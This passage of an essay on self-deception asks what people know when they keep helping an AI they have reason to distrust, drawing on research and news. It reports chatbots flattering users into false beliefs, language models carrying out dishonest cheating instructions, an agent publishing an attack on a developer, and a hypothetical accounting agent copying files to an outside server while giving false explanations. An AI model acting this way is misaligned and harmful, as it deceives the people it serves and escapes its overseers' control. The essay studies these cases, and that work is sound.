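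Longer interviews could show more about individuals. *Deconversion Revisited* (Streib, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports new interviews with 45 of the participants about ten years after the original study, and the project has completed a fourth round, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Faith journeys are fluid*. Most of the leavers had already left when the interviews began. Gudrun and Werner are a partial exception, because in 2003 they were leaving a second group, a Charismatic church that practised healing by the laying on of hands. Researchers can compare what the couple said about that church in 2003 with what they said in 2013 and 2018, but there is no such record of their years as Witnesses.

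Even a clear record of doubt is hard to interpret without knowing how many loyal members have the same doubts. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members have serious doubts, and ten of those 60 leave. All ten can truthfully say they had doubts for years, but the other 50 doubters stayed. Charles Laughead, the doctor who waited for a flying saucer, for example, admitted to months of doubt but went on believing in spacemen.

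Mother Teresa left one of the best-known private records of religious doubt. In a 1959 letter addressed to Jesus, which she gave to a confessor, she wrote that she had many unanswered questions and was "afraid to uncover them". Her letters became widely known only in 2007, ten years after her death, and she never left the Church. If she had left in 1960, the letter would have looked like proof that deep down she had always known her faith was false.

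## People who help an AI they have reason to distrust

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend and would reject. Someone who works with such a system might see warning signs and explain them away, as Clifford's shipowner did with signs that his ship was unsound. There is little direct evidence on whether people who do this know what they are doing, because nobody seems to have measured what they believe at the time. Researchers have studied people who get a machine to cheat for them and people whom chatbots have flattered or misled. AI company staff have also argued in public about their own motives. Much of the evidence has to come from human cases that don't involve AI, such as Madoff's feeder funds and Dorothy Martin's followers.

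### Asking a machine for more money

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent for each point they reported over ten die rolls. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple computer program to do it. The first experiment had 597 participants. In the second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same.

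| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them themselves | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a person had to tell the program, for example, to report a two as a six. The dial let people ask for more money without saying how to get it. Köbis and colleagues think people cheated more with the dial because they could plausibly deny that they had meant to cheat.

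Fewer people probably meant to cheat than the 15% honesty rate suggests. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. The fall in honesty from 95% to 75% is stronger evidence, because people who gave explicit rules had to spell out each false report. They could not hide the cheating from themselves, yet more people cheated this way than when reporting the rolls in person. Delegating to a machine seems to make cheating easier even for people who know exactly what it will do.

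The dial probably spared people from saying what they wanted more than it kept them ignorant. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) describes a version with written instructions, in which one participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", which shows that the participant had already thought of cheating.

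About a quarter of people's written instructions asked for some dishonesty, whether they were writing to a machine or to another person. Human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the fully dishonest instructions in this task and a similar one about taxes, while four language models, all since superseded, carried out 60–95%.

Those machines did what their users wanted, so the users had no misalignment to overlook. The experiments suggest why a manager might give an AI a vague sales target and never ask how the AI met it, but they can't show what she would do if she had evidence that the AI was working against her.

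### Flattery from a chatbot

A chatbot can also give its users reasons to ignore a warning. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on it. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which most outsiders had thought them wrong. On a seven-point scale of how right they were, those who read a flattering reply from an AI rated themselves 2.04 points higher than those who read a critical one. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, and the difference was 1.04 points. People who got flattery were also less willing to make amends, but they trusted the chatbot more.

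People don't seem to recognise the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and his colleagues found that people considered flattering chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. People enjoyed the flattering chatbots because these validated them, but became more certain because the chatbots gave them one-sided facts. If so, they need not have wanted to believe what they ended up believing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found a similar effect when people tried to discover a hidden rule behind some numbers. A chatbot that offered examples to fit their guesses made them more confident and less likely to find the rule, though they had little reason to prefer one rule to another.

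A chatbot can mislead people in this way without saying anything false. Suppose a man's theory is wrong, and each relevant fact has a 40% chance of seeming to support it, compared with 60% if the theory were right. Each day the chatbot finds two facts and tells him the one that better supports his theory. At least one of the two will seem to support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). That is about as much support as he would expect for a true theory if the facts were chosen at random, so if he thinks they are, his theory will seem right to him.

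This example simplifies a model from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulations, users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them were less likely to become convinced of a falsehood, but some still did, even though they reasoned perfectly. Neither paradox of self-deception arises here, because the deceiver and the victim are separate. The user may still be responsible for asking only the chatbot.

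### Users who carried on

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in 2025 and came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

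Brooks asked 50 times, so he wasn't avoiding the question, but he kept asking the source he doubted, much as Madoff's investors relied on Madoff's own statements. He finally stopped believing in his discovery after describing it to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which answered that it was almost certainly false. If he had secretly known that already, he would have had good reason not to ask Gemini.

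KION, a Californian television station, reported on "James", who built a computer in his basement to house a chatbot he believed was conscious. The chatbot suggested he describe the project as "an Alexa that listens better". Someone who uses such a cover story knows that other people would object, but he may think they would be wrong to, so the concealment is weak evidence that he doubts the AI himself.

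Some users may have been too ill for "self-deception" to be the right description. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group and found signs of delusions in 102. About 60% of the reports from relatives, partners and friends mentioned a loss of insight, compared with 22% of those from the users themselves. Family and friends may have been describing worse cases, but people who have lost insight may also be unable to report it. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine users from a similar support group, some of whom had rejected their families' concerns. One said, "I was just wrong", unlike the ex-members who say they always knew.

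Other users campaign for chatbots without any obvious break with reality. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts and found people posting manifestos for chatbot characters they believed they had awakened. When forums shut the posts down, the users continued posting elsewhere. Many added that they knew little about the subject and that the ideas only "might" be important. These disclaimers could express the suspicion that Mele thinks self-deceivers have, or they could just be polite.

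A person can also help an AI openly and on principle. One commenter on a follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, had read Lopez's warning and still opposed research on alignment and on making AI systems accept correction, saying it would make them more "slavelike". The commenter isn't hiding anything, though people may think this position is reckless.

### The dispute about AI company staff

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized" the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were locked in a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill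 everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

People who say such things recognize the danger. If they are deceiving themselves, it is more likely about whether their own work makes things better. Their critics point out that they have a motive to do so. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* why he was joining Anthropic, a commenter objected to his taking shares in the company. The commenter thought that someone who evaluates an AI's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by concluding that the AI is unsafe.

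A company could also take reckless risks without anyone rationalising them. In a discussion of *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, one commenter asks whether a company would keep supporting someone whose work on extreme risks never helped its products. If it wouldn't, the company might end up with staff whose honest opinions happen to suit it.

The staff give several reasons for staying. Coxon says many at Anthropic think that no rival would act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of learning to build powerful AI safely. Marks also mentions fear of less responsible competitors, along with commercial pressure. Another commenter in the same discussion says that employees expect a successful company to argue for good policies and take cheap precautions that another company in its place would skip. The commenter thinks it is unclear how wrong this reasoning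 is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI, but he also favours binding rules to slow development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research.

People with no shares in these companies could accept the same arguments, and the evidence doesn't settle them. Suppose a safety team lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%, but its company's success raises it again by making rivals move faster. One researcher thinks this adds 0.3 percentage points and joins the team, while another thinks it adds 0.7 and refuses. Neither has to be deceiving themselves, because nobody can measure the increase.

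But wishes can easily influence an estimate this vague. Staff at several companies may each believe their company is the most responsible, and at most one group can be right. An employee could check their reasoning by asking whether they would accept it from a rival's staff, or by writing down in advance what would make them leave.

### Four helpers

Suppose an AI agent runs a freight company's accounts. It has started copying files to an outside server and giving false explanations, and four employees help keep it running. Ruth has never checked what it does. Colin finds an innocent explanation for each warning. Marta spent six years building the system and defends it. Hugh praises it at work but tells his wife he thinks it is dangerous. The table applies the three questions about knowledge to them, based on how people have behaved in similar human cases.

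| | Ever believed the AI was misaligned? | Does the truth still guide them? | Would they state it if a great deal depended on being right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | No | Only if she avoids these logs in particular | Only after looking |
| Colin | Probably not | Perhaps, if his explanations come too readily | Only after considering the warnings together |
| Marta | Possibly | Yes, if she protects herself from the AI | Perhaps |
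| Hugh | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On any of the philosophers' accounts, Ruth doesn't know that the AI is misaligned, though a court might treat her as knowing if she suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. The anonymous operator of an AI agent called MJ Rathbun may be a real example. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, after he rejected its code. The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before it was published. That might excuse the operator for the attack, but Shambaugh points out, in a post copied on Longterm Wiki, that the operator never explained why the agent was left running for another six days.

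Colin is self-deceived on Mele's account if he explains the warnings away because he wants the AI to be safe, even though he doesn't know it is unsafe. Like the church member who put her doubts on a shelf one at a time, he has never worked out what the warnings imply together. But if he had an excuse ready before reading the latest warning, he would probably have some idea of what it said.

Marta is the hardest case. Like Charles Laughead, she may feel she has too much to lose by doubting, and each year of work gives her another reason to commit further. But someone who has put work into an AI can still defend it honestly. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, some of the users who protested had built their working methods around it. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, others were attached to it as a companion. Users in either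 group could want it back without believing anything false about it.

Suppose Marta tells everyone the AI is safe but keeps her bank details where it can't reach them. Audi would say she knows it is unsafe and sincerely says the opposite. Schwitzgebel could say she knows it is unsafe but is in a state of in-between belief. For Mele, a suspicion that it is unsafe would be enough to explain what she does, as with Dr Androvna's will. If she instead lets the AI manage her savings, she probably does believe it is safe.

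If Hugh has good grounds for thinking the AI is misaligned and is confident enough to count as believing it, he knows it on every account. If he thinks there is only a 30% chance, he suspects it. Either way, he is practising Ketman and isn't deceiving himself about the AI. He may still deceive himself about why he stays, for example by deciding every quarter to report the AI once the accounts are closed.
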